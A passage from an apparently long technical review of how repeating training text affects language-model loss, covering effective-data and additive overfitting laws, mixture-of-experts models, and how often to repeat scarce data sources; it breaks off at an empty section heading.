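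Mixture-of-experts models have fewer tokens per total parameter, since developers can add experts without adding much computation per token. Kimi K2.6 would have needed 36 trillion tokens to match Nemotron 3 Ultra's 36 tokens per total parameter. A commenter on the LessWrong post *my picture of the present in ai* guesses that Anthropic's Mythos has about 10 trillion total parameters, with perhaps 800 billion active. A model of that size trained on 40 trillion unique tokens would have 4 tokens per total parameter and could store about a third of the unpredictable information in them. These sizes are speculative, but if they are roughly right, the largest closed models are much closer to the storage threshold than any open model in the table.

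### Checking the forecast against Claude

Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) states that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), this figure includes reinforcement learning, so pretraining alone took less.

Villalobos and colleagues expected a compute-optimal run to need the whole stock of text at 5 × 10^28 operations, 500 times more. If compute grows fourfold a year, reaching that level would take about four and a half years. That would put full use of the stock in 2031 instead of 2028, still within their range.

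The number of tokens that 10^26 operations allow depends on the model's size, which Anthropic doesn't publish, so these numbers are only illustrative. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guessed that some recent Claude models have about 450 billion active parameters. At that size, 10^26 operations allow at most 37 trillion tokens, or 82 per active parameter. With 100 billion active parameters, they allow up to 167 trillion tokens, which is more than the estimated supply of unique text. Under this compute limit, the supply therefore seems comfortable if the models are large, but could fall short if they are small and heavily overtrained. Even then, the small models would be far from overparameterized, with more than 1,000 tokens per active parameter after allowing for repeats.

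Nesov also points out that "most" doesn't rule out the largest Claude models having used more than 10^26 operations. These models matter most here because they have the most parameters.

Pretraining has not stalled, whatever the supply of text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. It is unclear from this estimate whether OpenAI found more text, used its text better or generated new text. The same article reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, which shows that models can improve without better pretraining. Such gains weaken the link between growth in compute and demand for text.

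### Private and licensed text

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around 1,000 trillion tokens before filtering. Adding both to the indexed web would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half, because demand for training text grows so quickly. They also doubt that developers could use much of this text, because training on private messages would seriously violate privacy, social media posts are probably of lower quality than web pages, and competing companies control the platforms. Paying people to write enough new text would also be impractical, since 10 million people typing full time would produce about 70 trillion words a year at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

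Developers buy specialized data. Yao (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场* ("The large-model contest enters its second half"), describes how the American company Snorkel AI moved from selling labeling tools to selling finished datasets and tripled its valuation to more than $3.5 billion within a year. In one medical project, specialists wrote eight rules for classifying patient records and checked them against 3,200 records that experts had labeled by hand. Datasets like this are valuable for their accuracy, but they are tiny next to a training set of 20 trillion tokens, so buying them hardly changes the number of unique tokens per parameter. A developer has to repeat them many times to make them a noticeable share of the mixture.

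## How does loss change as the same text is repeated?

Training on a large text collection a few times lowers held-out loss almost as much as training once on a collection several times larger. After that, each epoch helps less, and eventually the loss starts to rise. Researchers broadly agree on this pattern but disagree about when the rise begins and which formula describes it.

### Four epochs against one

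Muennighoff and colleagues ran the best-known experiments, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025. They trained over 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens (counting repeats) and for up to 1,500 epochs. Most of the text came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages. They always repeated the whole dataset, shuffled it after every epoch, and made each smaller dataset a subset of the larger ones.

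The largest comparison in "Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" used two models with 8.7 billion parameters, trained with the same amount of computing power. One trained for a single epoch on 178 billion unique tokens, while the other trained for four epochs on 44 billion, so three quarters of its training text was repeated. The model trained on repeated text finished with a held-out loss only 0.5 percent higher.

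Test scores followed the same pattern. Models with 2.8 billion parameters each processed 55 billion tokens and were then scored on 19 language tests, on a scale where guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100. The average was 20.9 after one epoch and 20.6 after four, a difference within the normal variation between runs. It fell to 19.2 after 14 epochs and 14.1 after 44.

### Effective data

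To fit these results into the Chinchilla law, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the number of processed tokens with "effective data" (D′), the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. They assumed that each repetition of a token is worth a fixed fraction, 1 − δ, of the one before. With U unique tokens and R repetitions, this gives

D′ = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)^R U

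This is a geometric series, and everything after the first U adds up to

U × (1 − δ)/δ × (1 − (1 − δ)^R)

They call the constant (1 − δ)/δ R*. When δ is small, (1 − δ)^R is close to e^(−R/R*), so

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

D′ is almost equal to the number of processed tokens when there are few repetitions, and it approaches a ceiling of U(1 + R*) as repetitions increase. The fit gave R* = 15.4, so each repetition is worth about 6 percent less than the previous one.

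A matching term reduces the value of excess parameters. In the original Chinchilla law, growing a model from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the loss by the same amount whether the training text has a billion tokens or only one. To correct this, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced N with

N′ = U_N + U_N·R_N*·(1 − e^(−R_N/R_N*))

Here U_N is the compute-optimal number of parameters for the unique text, and R_N is N/U_N − 1, so a model twice that size has an R_N of 1. If the model is smaller than compute-optimal, N′ equals N. The fitted R_N* was 5.3, so excess parameters lose value faster than repeated tokens. For 100 billion unique tokens, U_N is about 5 billion, and no model could have more than about 32 billion effective parameters. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the law, this second term almost disappeared, which matters for the dispute over whether to add parameters or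 epochs.

With both changes, the law explained 78 percent of the variation in loss across 182 runs, compared with 14 percent for the unmodified Chinchilla law. For the two 8.7-billion-parameter models, it gave a difference in loss of 0.7 percent, close to the measured 0.5 percent.

### What repetition adds to 100 billion tokens

The table applies the formula to 100 billion unique tokens, with R* rounded to 15. The last column shows the extra loss from limited text, calculated with the constants that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted for C4.

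| Epochs | Processed tokens | Equivalent fresh tokens | Added by the last epoch | Extra loss from limited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | 100 billion | 0.20 |
| 4 | 400 billion | 372 billion | 85 billion | 0.12 |
| 16 | 1,600 billion | 1,050 billion | 38 billion | 0.09 |
| 40 | 4,000 billion | 1,490 billion | 8 billion | 0.08 |
| No limit | No limit | 1,600 billion | 0 | 0.07 |

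Going from one epoch to four takes four times the computing power and lowers the loss by 0.07. Going from four to 40 multiplies the computing power by another ten and lowers the loss by only 0.05. By this formula, the factor of 3 to 5 that Villalobos and colleagues allowed for repetition in their forecast corresponds to roughly three to six epochs.

### Why the formula cannot describe overfitting

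Effective data never decreases as epochs are added, so the formula cannot predict a rise in loss. But in some runs by Muennighoff and colleagues, including ones with 44 epochs, the held-out loss began to rise partway through training, and the formula badly underestimated the final loss.

The researchers left badly overfitted runs out of the fit, along with most of the runs that showed double descent, in which the loss had risen at 200 epochs but fell again with more epochs. They argued that predicting the exact damage has little practical value, because a developer can stop training or use a smaller model. They also tried a version of the law that allows for such damage, fitted to 296 runs including the bad ones, but it overestimated the value of repeated text.

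Their argument works for a developer watching one run. It's less helpful for planning, because the learning rate (the size of each update to the parameters) usually decreases on a schedule set by the run's planned length. The developer therefore has to choose the number of epochs in advance, and a formula fitted mainly to successful runs will make long runs look safer than they are.

In small experiments, it isn't rare for repetition to raise loss. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single epoch on the same amount of unique text ended with a higher loss. An effective-data law could match those runs only if repeated tokens had negative value.

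### An additive penalty

Lovelace and colleagues separate the benefit of repetition from its harm. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens from FineWeb, another filtered web collection.

They first fitted the ordinary Chinchilla law to 60 single-epoch runs. They then used it to predict the losses of 81 multi-epoch runs as if every repeated token were fresh. The actual losses were higher, and the difference, or residual, is the cost of repetition. For a given model and dataset, the residual grew as a power of the number of repetitions. It was also larger for larger models and for smaller datasets. The simplest formula with these properties is

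L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

The first three terms are the Chinchilla law with repeated tokens counted as if they were new. The last term is the overfitting penalty, which is zero for a single epoch. P was 0.023 on FineWeb, so each repetition adds 0.023 to the loss at one unique token per parameter and about 0.001 at 20 unique tokens per parameter.

A more flexible version with four constants gives the penalty as P·R^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ, where δ is now an exponent on the number of repetitions. The table below uses the FineWeb constants for a model with 250 million parameters trained on 200 million unique tokens. The last column gives results from the effective-data formula, with R* fitted to the same experiments as 7.8 instead of 15.4.

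| Epochs | Extra loss from limited text | Overfitting penalty | Loss by the additive law | Loss by the effective-data law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.01 | 3.55 | 3.55 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 3.30 | 3.32 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 3.41 | 3.08 |

The two laws predict nearly the same loss up to eight epochs. Beyond that, the effective-data law predicts that the loss will keep falling, while the additive law predicts that it will rise. Under the additive law, further training lowers the loss by 0.15 over the second eight epochs, but overfitting raises it by 0.35.

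### How fast the damage grows

On FineWeb, the fitted penalty grows as the number of repetitions to the power 1.68. Doubling the repetitions therefore multiplies the penalty by 3.2, and each extra epoch adds more to it than the last. Doubling the size of the model multiplies the penalty by 2.5, and halving the unique text multiplies it by 1.8.

Lovelace and colleagues also conclude that the penalty grows faster than linearly in N/U, but the evidence for this is weaker. In a two-constant version of the law, the exponent on N/U was 1.05, with an uncertainty of 0.19, so it could easily be 1. If the growth is faster than linear, halving the unique tokens per parameter would more than double the penalty from each repetition, which would make a fall in that ratio more worrying.

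When they refitted the laws to the C4 runs of Muennighoff and colleagues, the exponent on N/U was 0.58, so the damage grew more slowly than the ratio. The exponent on repetitions in the four-constant law was 1.04, almost linear. The faster growth may therefore depend on the text or the training method. Even a linear penalty eventually makes the loss rise, because each extra epoch helps less than the last.

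### How well the laws fit

Lovelace and colleagues compared the laws on three sets of experiments: their FineWeb runs, a repeat on FineWeb-Edu, a more heavily filtered collection, and 158 of the C4 runs. The C4 set went up to 64 epochs and included some of the overfitted runs missing from the original fit. The percentages are the share of variation in multi-epoch loss that each law explains.

| Law | Constants fitted for repetition | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | C4 |
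|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective data | 1 | 58% | 63% | 84% |
| Effective data and parameters | 2 | 58% | 63% | 87% |
| Additive, P·R·N/U | 1 | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Additive, with an exponent on N/U | 2 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Additive, four constants | 4 | 99% | 99% | 96% |

The simplest additive law does better than both effective-data laws on every dataset and has no more fitted constants than they do. The C4 result is the most convincing because Lovelace and colleagues didn't use those runs to develop the formula. But they did refit its constants for C4, and P fell from 0.023 to 0.003. Stronger weight decay also lowers P. A developer could probably rely on the form of the law but would have to measure P again for a new training setup.

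These laws mostly describe training with fixed settings. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) criticizes existing recommendations for keeping the same settings at every scale. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, instead tuned the number of epochs, learning rate and weight decay for each of 20 combinations of model size and unique text. They fitted the best loss they could reach with a formula called SoftQ:

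L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

R is absent because Xu and colleagues had already chosen the best number of epochs for each combination. The limits on parameters and text are inside the same bracket, so the value of more text depends on the size of the model. In their experiments, extra unique text helped large models more than small ones. The Chinchilla law can't reproduce this because its terms for parameters and text are separate. SoftQ's typical error was 0.008, compared with 0.023 for the law of Muennighoff and colleagues. Xu and colleagues didn't test the additive penalty, so it's unclear whether it would do better than SoftQ on tuned runs.

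### Measuring the value of a repeated token

A fitted formula can give a misleading value for repeated text if its shape is wrong. Chai and Xiong avoided this problem by training each model size on several amounts of fresh text for one epoch. For each repeated run, they then looked up how much fresh text would have given the same loss.

A token in the second epoch was worth 87 to 102 percent of a fresh one. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to half after about

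2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

epochs, where D/N is the number of processed tokens per parameter. That is four or five epochs at ratios up to 20, and about ten at a ratio of 300. The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues reaches the same point only after about 25 epochs, or about 13 with the R* from FineWeb. Part of the difference probably comes from the training method, since Chai and Xiong used no weight decay.

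They also compared each repeated run with a run on the same number of fresh tokens. The extra loss grew as R·N/U to the power 1.07, which is very close to the simplest additive penalty. When they added such a term to the Chinchilla law, the typical error was 3 percent, compared with 13 percent for an effective-data law. This is good independent support for R·N/U as the quantity to track.

If the FineWeb value of P held for much larger models, four epochs at 9 unique tokens per parameter, as in the earlier Nemotron 3 Ultra example, would add only 0.008 to the loss. Even at the storage threshold, around 1.4 unique tokens per parameter, four epochs would add about 0.05. These estimates are large extrapolations from models with at most about a billion parameters, but they suggest that a model with room to store nearly all its training text could train on it several times with little increase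 in its held-out loss.

### Why more text allows more epochs

*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) argues that repetition multiplies the value of a large dataset by more than that of a small one. The effective-data formula instead uses the same R* for every dataset, so 16 epochs multiply the value of small and large datasets by the same factor. The paper defines the effective reuse rate as how many times larger a dataset would have to be for one epoch on it to match the loss of K epochs on the original. If ten epochs on a dataset give the same loss as one epoch on six times as much data, the rate is 6.

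They calculated this rate for linear regression, a much simpler problem in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. The training data contain random noise, and training adjusts the weights after each example. They used the best constant learning rate for each run.

After K epochs on n examples, the error has two main parts. The first comes from incomplete training and shrinks roughly as log(Kn)/(Kn), so repeated examples reduce it as well as fresh ones do. The second comes from the noise in those particular n examples. It shrinks as 1/n, and repetition can't reduce it. After one epoch, the first part is larger by a factor that grows with log n, so repetition works well until the first part has fallen to the size of the second, which takes a number of epochs proportional to log n.

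The effective reuse rate is close to K when K is much smaller than log n, and levels off at a constant times log n when K is much larger. The constant is one quarter if all inputs vary equally and independently, which puts the ceiling at about 3.5 for a million examples and 5.2 for a billion.

The useful number of epochs can grow much faster with dataset size when some features of the data are rare, as many words are in ordinary text. Yan and colleagues also studied a noise-free problem in which the probability of feature i appearing falls as a power of i, and rarer features have weaker effects on training. A larger dataset contains more of these rare features, but the model needs many passes to learn them. The useful number of epochs grows as a power of the dataset size, n. In one simulation, the theory predicted an exponent of 2/7, or 0.286, and the measured value was 0.279. At that rate,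 a dataset a thousand times larger could support about seven times as many useful epochs.

They tested the idea on a language model with 300 million parameters, using 200 million to 2 billion unique tokens and up to 100 epochs. They recorded when the effective reuse rate fell to three quarters of the number of epochs. This happened later with larger datasets, but ten times as much text delayed it by less than two epochs.

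This experiment is also consistent with the additive law. The model stayed the same size, so the larger datasets had more unique tokens per parameter as well as more text in total, and either could explain the result. The logarithm in the theory depends on the learning rate being constant. If the learning rate falls during training, as it usually does in practice, the effective reuse rate in the first regression problem can't exceed a fixed limit, however large n is.

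### What equal loss leaves open

All these laws predict held-out loss, which is an average over many tokens. In the comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues, repeating text raised the loss by 0.5 percent, or about 0.01 on a loss of roughly 2.2. If that increase all came from one token in a hundred, the model trained on repeated text would give the correct token about a third as much probability there as the model trained without repetition. A model could therefore get much worse at predicting tokens that require a general procedure while its average loss barely changed.

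Models with similar losses do differ in this way. Xu and colleagues compared two 1.4-billion-parameter models, one of which was also trained to predict text with some of the input hidden. Their average losses differed by only 0.03. But the model with the extra training gave the correct token at least 2.7 times as much probability as the other did on 6.6 percent of tokens, and the reverse was true on 5.4 percent.

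A model with a lower loss can still do worse on tasks. Lovelace and colleagues trained two models on 500 million unique tokens with the same amount of computation. One had 700 million parameters and trained for ten epochs, while the other had 950 million and trained for seven. The larger model had the lower held-out loss, 2.96 against 3.02, but did slightly worse on average across 19 tasks.

Training loss gives some information that held-out loss doesn't. Muennighoff and colleagues found that models trained for more epochs on fewer unique tokens had lower training losses, even when their held-out losses were slightly higher. Those models had learned things about their training text that didn't help with new text. But a small gap between the two losses doesn't prove that a model generalizes well. When Chai and Xiong repeated each portion of the text many times in a row before moving to the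 next, the gap in loss between text the model had trained on and new text nearly disappeared, while the held-out loss rose sharply.

Held-out text usually comes from the same sources as the training text, so it contains many of the same kinds of cases. A model with a large enough table of narrow rules could therefore get the same loss on it as a model with a general procedure. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to test them on problems the table doesn't cover or examine their internal computations.

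## Which models and which data mixtures does repetition hurt most?

Most of the experiments behind these laws used dense models, which apply all their parameters to every token, and repeated all the training data the same number of times. Most large open models are mixtures of experts, trained on sources that repeat at very different rates. Repetition hurts mixture-of-experts models sooner than dense ones, and fresh text from other sources only partly offsets the harm from repeating a source.

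### Mixture-of-experts models against dense ones

Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, trained both kinds of model with 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters. Every model processed about 20 tokens per active parameter, so models with the same number of active parameters needed about the same computing power. The researchers varied how many of those tokens were unique. The smallest models, for example, could train on 1.6 billion unique tokens once or on 50 million unique tokens for 32 epochs.

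Dense models got slightly worse at eight epochs and much worse beyond 64. Mixture-of-experts models were already noticeably worse at four epochs. They still beat dense models at 16 epochs but did worse than them at 32. The table shows results for two of the smallest models, averaged over five training runs. The held-out loss is also averaged over 11 text collections.

| Model | Total parameters | Training loss, 1 epoch | Training loss, 32 epochs | Held-out loss, 1 epoch | Held-out loss, 32 epochs |
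|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 82 million | 4.57 | 4.27 | 4.81 | 5.48 |
| 64 experts, 4 active | 244 million | 4.26 | 3.17 | 4.46 | 6.32 |

The damage from repetition depended on total parameters. It grew when the researchers added experts or made each expert larger, even though the number of active parameters stayed the same. Repetition hurt a dense model with 194 million parameters more than a sparse model with 158 million total parameters, but less than a sparse model with 244 million. Even parameters that are inactive for most tokens can store details of the tokens that activate them.

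*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) instead compares models with equal total parameters, and the sparse models still do better. A sparse model with 7 billion total parameters, about 20 percent of them active, beat a dense model of the same size trained with the same total computation and the same 68 billion unique tokens. The sparse model used less computation per token, so it needed several epochs to reach that total. But training for more than two epochs always left the 7-billion-parameter models worse than training on the same number of fresh tokens. Repetition hurt knowledge more than reasoning. It lowered the sparse model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25 percent, from 32.9 to 24.6, although the model's score on a Chinese counterpart didn't fall.

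### Why experts are vulnerable

A router chooses which experts process each token. Jha and colleagues suspected that the router settles on its choices early, so that each expert trains on the same small part of the text in every epoch. If four of a layer's 64 experts are active for each token, the average expert trains on one token in 16, or about 3 million of 50 million unique tokens. The corresponding part of a dense model trains on all 50 million.

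They tested this by checking how often a token's top expert stayed the same between model snapshots taken 200 training steps apart. Agreement was near chance at the first snapshot, reached 60 percent a tenth of the way through training, and passed 95 percent by the end. Models trained with more repetition generally had slightly more stable routing.

The researchers also removed one expert at a time from the trained models and measured how much the held-out loss rose. In a model with 16 experts, the rise was 1.1 times as large after 32 epochs as after one. In a model with 128 experts, it was 2.3 times as large. Repetition therefore makes these models depend more on individual experts, especially when there are many.

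Dropout, which sets randomly chosen outputs to zero during training, reduced both this dependence and the overfitting. So did three related methods, which mask outputs within experts, whole experts, or whole layers. With strong enough masking, sparse models beat dense ones even beyond 64 epochs. But no method fully made up for the lack of fresh text, and strong dropout hurt models trained with little repetition.

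Jha and colleagues conclude that dropout works without loosening the routing, which suggests the main problem is what each expert learns. Their text and charts are inconsistent about whether dropout makes routing slightly more or less stable. Adding noise to the router's input had no clear effect, and weight decay had almost none. The weight decay result is hard to reconcile with Lovelace and colleagues' work on the additive overfitting law, which found that stronger weight decay shrinks the penalty considerably.

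Having few active parameters isn't harmful in itself. In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained models with half or more of their individual parameters at zero, repeatedly removing small parameters and adding new ones elsewhere during training. When they fitted the effective-data formula, R* was 4.4 for dense models and 6.9 for models with half their parameters at zero, so repeated text stayed useful for longer in the sparse models. Unlike a mixture-of-experts model, such a model has no large reserve of inactive parameters to store text in. The constant changes to its connections may also act somewhat like dropout.

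### From small tests to large sparse models

Jha and colleagues' largest sparse model had 8.5 billion total parameters, about one sixty-fifth as many as Nemotron 3 Ultra. It had 8.5 total parameters for every active one, while Trinity Large has 31. Even the study's largest models scored near chance on most question-answering tests.

The small models also had much less text for their size. At four epochs, the 8.5-billion-parameter model had 0.6 unique tokens per total parameter, while Nemotron 3 Ultra would have 9 in the earlier four-epoch example. Under the additive law, the penalty is proportional to N/U, so the damage from each repetition would be about 15 times smaller at Nemotron 3 Ultra's ratio.

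But one experiment casts doubt on this reassurance. Jha and colleagues quadrupled both the unique and the total text for their smallest models and kept the number of epochs the same. The additive law predicts that this would cut the penalty to a quarter, yet the response to repetition looked almost unchanged. If the number of epochs matters more than the amount of text per parameter, repetition could start to hurt large sparse models after only a few epochs, despite their huge training sets.

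The most heavily repeated sources may already be close to the tested range. In the earlier example, a 550-billion-parameter model trains eight times on half a trillion curated tokens, so it has only 0.9 unique curated tokens per total parameter. This case differs from the experiment because the rest of the mixture contains 16 trillion fresh tokens.

### How errors build up across epochs

In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) explain late overfitting with a simplified model that can be analyzed exactly. The model predicts a number from N fixed random features of the input, and training adjusts one weight per feature. Every epoch goes through the same P training examples in the same batches and order.

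In the first epoch, each update moves the weights toward both the general pattern in the data and the accidental features of that batch. When the batch returns in the second epoch, the weights already reflect those features, and the next update builds on the earlier one.

The theory tracks how errors at different times are correlated and how a small change at one step affects the error at every later step. Each reuse of a batch adds to these dependencies across epochs. As they accumulate, the gap between training loss and test loss grows.

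Whether the test loss eventually rises depends on how N compares with P. The rise is worst when they are equal, because there is then essentially only one exact fit. Double descent peaks at the interpolation threshold for the same reason. The examples barely constrain some combinations of weights, so an exact fit can push those combinations to extreme values. Gradient descent changes them most slowly, so the test loss rises late in training.

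For N = P, and with no random noise in the correct answers, the growing part of the test error is proportional to

P^−(a − 1 + b/2) × √τ

Here τ is training time, the number of updates times the learning rate. The constant b sets how quickly the features' variance falls from the most prominent feature to the rarest, and a sets how quickly their contribution to the correct answer falls. The growth begins when τ reaches about P^b and then doubles each time τ quadruples. If N and P differ, the growth levels off.

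Yang and colleagues also trained language models on FineWeb. A model with 85 million parameters, trained on 10 to 100 million unique tokens, reached its lowest held-out loss after about 9 to 14 epochs and then began to overfit. On 100 million tokens, the best number of epochs fell from 21 to 6 as models grew from 11 million to 680 million parameters. Larger models still generally reached a lower minimum held-out loss.

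The best number of epochs fell from 14 to 9 as the dataset grew from 10 to 100 million tokens. Yan and colleagues found the opposite, and the additive law also suggests that the number of useful epochs should rise with more text. The training method may partly explain this, because these runs used a constant learning rate without weight decay or dropout. Most settings also had only one run.

These experiments support the idea that overfitting comes late, but sooner in larger models. They don't test whether it is worst when N equals P, because a token of text isn't equivalent to an example in the theory, nor is a language-model parameter equivalent to a random feature. The theory also predicts that averaging the outputs of several separately trained models delays overfitting, and it did so in the FineWeb runs.

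### When a tenth of the text repeats

*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) reported that repeating even a small part of the training text at certain frequencies can severely harm a model's performance. It linked this harm to damage in circuits that help the model generalize, including ones that copy patterns.

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, measured this more precisely on models with 34 million to 344 million parameters. Fresh documents always supplied 90 percent of the training tokens. They filled the other 10 percent with anything from many documents repeated a few times to very few documents repeated thousands of times.

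Repetition did the most harm at intermediate repeat counts. At the worst count, held-out loss was 1.0 to 4.2 percent higher than without repetition. The worst case was about 50,000 tokens repeated 1,400 times for the 34-million-parameter model, and 4.5 million tokens repeated 155 times for the 344-million-parameter model.

A loss increase of a few percent can mean that a lot of computing power was wasted. The larger model, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, matched a model trained entirely on fresh text with 67 percent of the computing power. The smallest model matched one trained with 81 percent. If the repeated tokens had been merely useless, about a tenth of the computing power would have been wasted, so repetition must also have interfered with learning from the fresh text.

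Chudnovsky and colleagues explain the peak with another simplified model, a linear regression that can use only some of the features that determine the correct answer. The missing features act like random errors. Across ten different examples, these errors partly cancel, but ten copies of one example all have the same error. If each repeated example appears r times, the expected test error is

S × [1 + tr(M⁻¹ (C_u + r²C_d) M⁻¹)], where M = C_u + rC_d

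S is the strength of the missing features, C_u and C_d are matrices that summarize the visible features of the unique and repeated examples, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Repeating an example r times multiplies its contribution to what the model learns about its weights (M) by r, but multiplies its contribution to the error by r².

Repetition raises error most at an intermediate number of copies, when each repeated document has enough weight to distort the model and there are too many such documents to fit without harm. With few copies, the extra error is small. With very many, the model fits the repeated documents almost exactly, and further copies hardly change it. There are also fewer distinct documents to cause errors, because repeated text always fills the same tenth of training.

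By the earlier storage estimates, the 4.5 million repeated tokens in the worst case would take up only about 1 percent of the larger model's capacity. A model can therefore overfit part of its training text even when it is far too small to store all of it.

Across the models tested, the most harmful number of repeats was almost inversely proportional to model size. Extending the fitted trend gives about 53 repeats for a model with 1 billion parameters and 6 for one with 10 billion. Six repeats is within the range that developers use for curated text. At around 60 billion parameters, the formula gives less than one repeat, which is impossible, so the trend must change before models reach that size.

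### How often to repeat a scarce source

Other 2026 studies measure how many repetitions of the scarce source give the lowest loss on that source. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) ran more than 2,000 experiments with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. In the main series, they mixed 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German with an unlimited supply of English. The best number of epochs over the German text rose with training length and reached 15 to 20.

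Their law treats the two sources differently. If the scarce source has D_s unique tokens and makes up a share h of D processed tokens, the model goes over it r = hD/D_s times. The effective amount of text is

D_eff = (1 − h)D + τ·D_s·(1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁)))

Here τ is the value of a scarce token relative to a fresh one (it has nothing to do with training time), and r₁ plays the role of R* in the effective-data formula. The loss on the scarce source is then

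L = E + C/N^β + B·N^δ/D_eff^α + γh

The fresh text never loses value, so D_eff can keep growing after repetition has stopped helping. The factor N^δ makes a shortage of effective text hurt larger models more, and γh adds a penalty for giving the scarce source a large share. The law is useful but rough, since a developer who followed its recommended share would waste a median of 26 percent of the training tokens, compared with 88 percent for a law that treats repeated tokens as new.

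In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that the best number of epochs was much lower, at 5 or 6 for mathematics, 4 or 5 for code, and 3 or 4 for Wikipedia and medical text. Text that the model could predict well tolerated more repetition, with a correlation of −0.94 between the lowest loss on a source and its best number of epochs. Their explanation is that with each pass the model learns more real patterns but also fits more noise, and predictable text contains less noise.

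In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) studied a mixture in which a scarce source of 100 million tokens made up 80 percent of the text, so more epochs meant longer training. For a 520-million-parameter model trained on mathematical and scientific text, eight epochs gave a loss about 0.5 lower than 16 did, with half the training. Four epochs gave a higher loss than eight.

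| Study | Share of scarce source | Held constant as models grow | Best number of epochs | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedova and colleagues | Varied | Amount of scarce text and length of training | Up to 15–20 | Fewer epochs |
| Li and colleagues | 2.5% to 70% | Processed tokens per parameter | 3–6 | Slightly more epochs |
| Wang and Kanamori | 80% | Amount and share of scarce text | 8–12 at 520 million parameters | Fewer epochs |

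The apparent contradiction in the last column comes mostly from how much fresh text the larger models received. Li and colleagues gave larger models proportionally more text. When they fixed the amount of text instead, the best number of epochs fell as model size grew. The results of Sedova and colleagues fit this pattern. With 50 million German tokens, the best share of German in the training mixture was 9.5 percent for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9 percent for one with 539 million. If both figures refer to full training runs of 100 tokens per parameter, both models trained on the German text about 20 times.

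A scarce source can therefore keep roughly the same repeat count as models grow, as long as the supply of fresh text grows with them. Once general web text also runs out, larger models will have to repeat the scarce source less. Developers who reuse settings from small models could then get much worse results. When Wang and Kanamori applied the best repeat counts from an 80-million-parameter model to the 520-million-parameter one, the loss was 0.85 higher than necessary on medical papers and 2.5 higher on court decisions.

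The difference between 3 to 6 epochs and 15 to 20 is harder to explain. The data sources differ, and some of Sedova and colleagues' sources were much smaller relative to the rest of the mixture. The learning rate also matters, since Li and colleagues found that a model tolerates fewer repeats if its learning rate starts to fall early in training. None of these numbers can be assumed to hold in a different training setup.

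### Whether fresh text protects the repeated part

Mixing in fresh text raises the number of useful epochs, but by less than Sedova and colleagues' comparison suggests. They compare the 15 to 20 epochs at which their loss is lowest with the four epochs for which Muennighoff and colleagues found repeated text almost as good as fresh text. The FineWeb runs of Yang and colleagues, which mixed in no other text, allow a closer comparison. Their models of around 540 million parameters reached their lowest loss after roughly six or seven epochs. By that measure, mixing allows two to three times as many epochs, though differences in text and training make even this estimate uncertain.

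The protection also depends on what the fresh text contains. Jha and colleagues mixed unrepeated web pages with either computer code or academic papers, which they repeated up to 32 times. The web pages reduced overfitting on the papers, and more web text reduced it further. The web pages did not reduce overfitting on code, even when code made up only a tenth of the mixture. The researchers suggest that web pages are more like academic prose than like code, so learning from them keeps the model from fitting the papers too narrowly, but two sources are too few to establish this.

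Fresh text protects what the model learns from the rest of the mixture more than what it learns from the repeated source. In the same experiments, repeating code or papers raised the loss on web text only when the repeated source made up at least half of the training tokens. Li and colleagues also found that the loss on news and scientific papers barely changed when they replaced unique mathematical text with up to four passes over a smaller amount, keeping its share of the mixture fixed. When they did the same with Wikipedia, the loss on held-out Wikipedia text clearly rose after more than two passes.

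## When the text is fixed, does extra compute go into more parameters?

A developer who has run out of new text can spend extra compute on more passes over the same text or on a larger model. Only a larger model lowers the number of unique tokens per parameter. A shortage of text therefore produces overparameterized models only if a larger model is the better use of the extra compute.

Muennighoff and colleagues advised developers to train smaller models than the Chinchilla law suggests, for more epochs, whereas Lovelace and colleagues advise larger models and fewer epochs.

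### A test at equal compute

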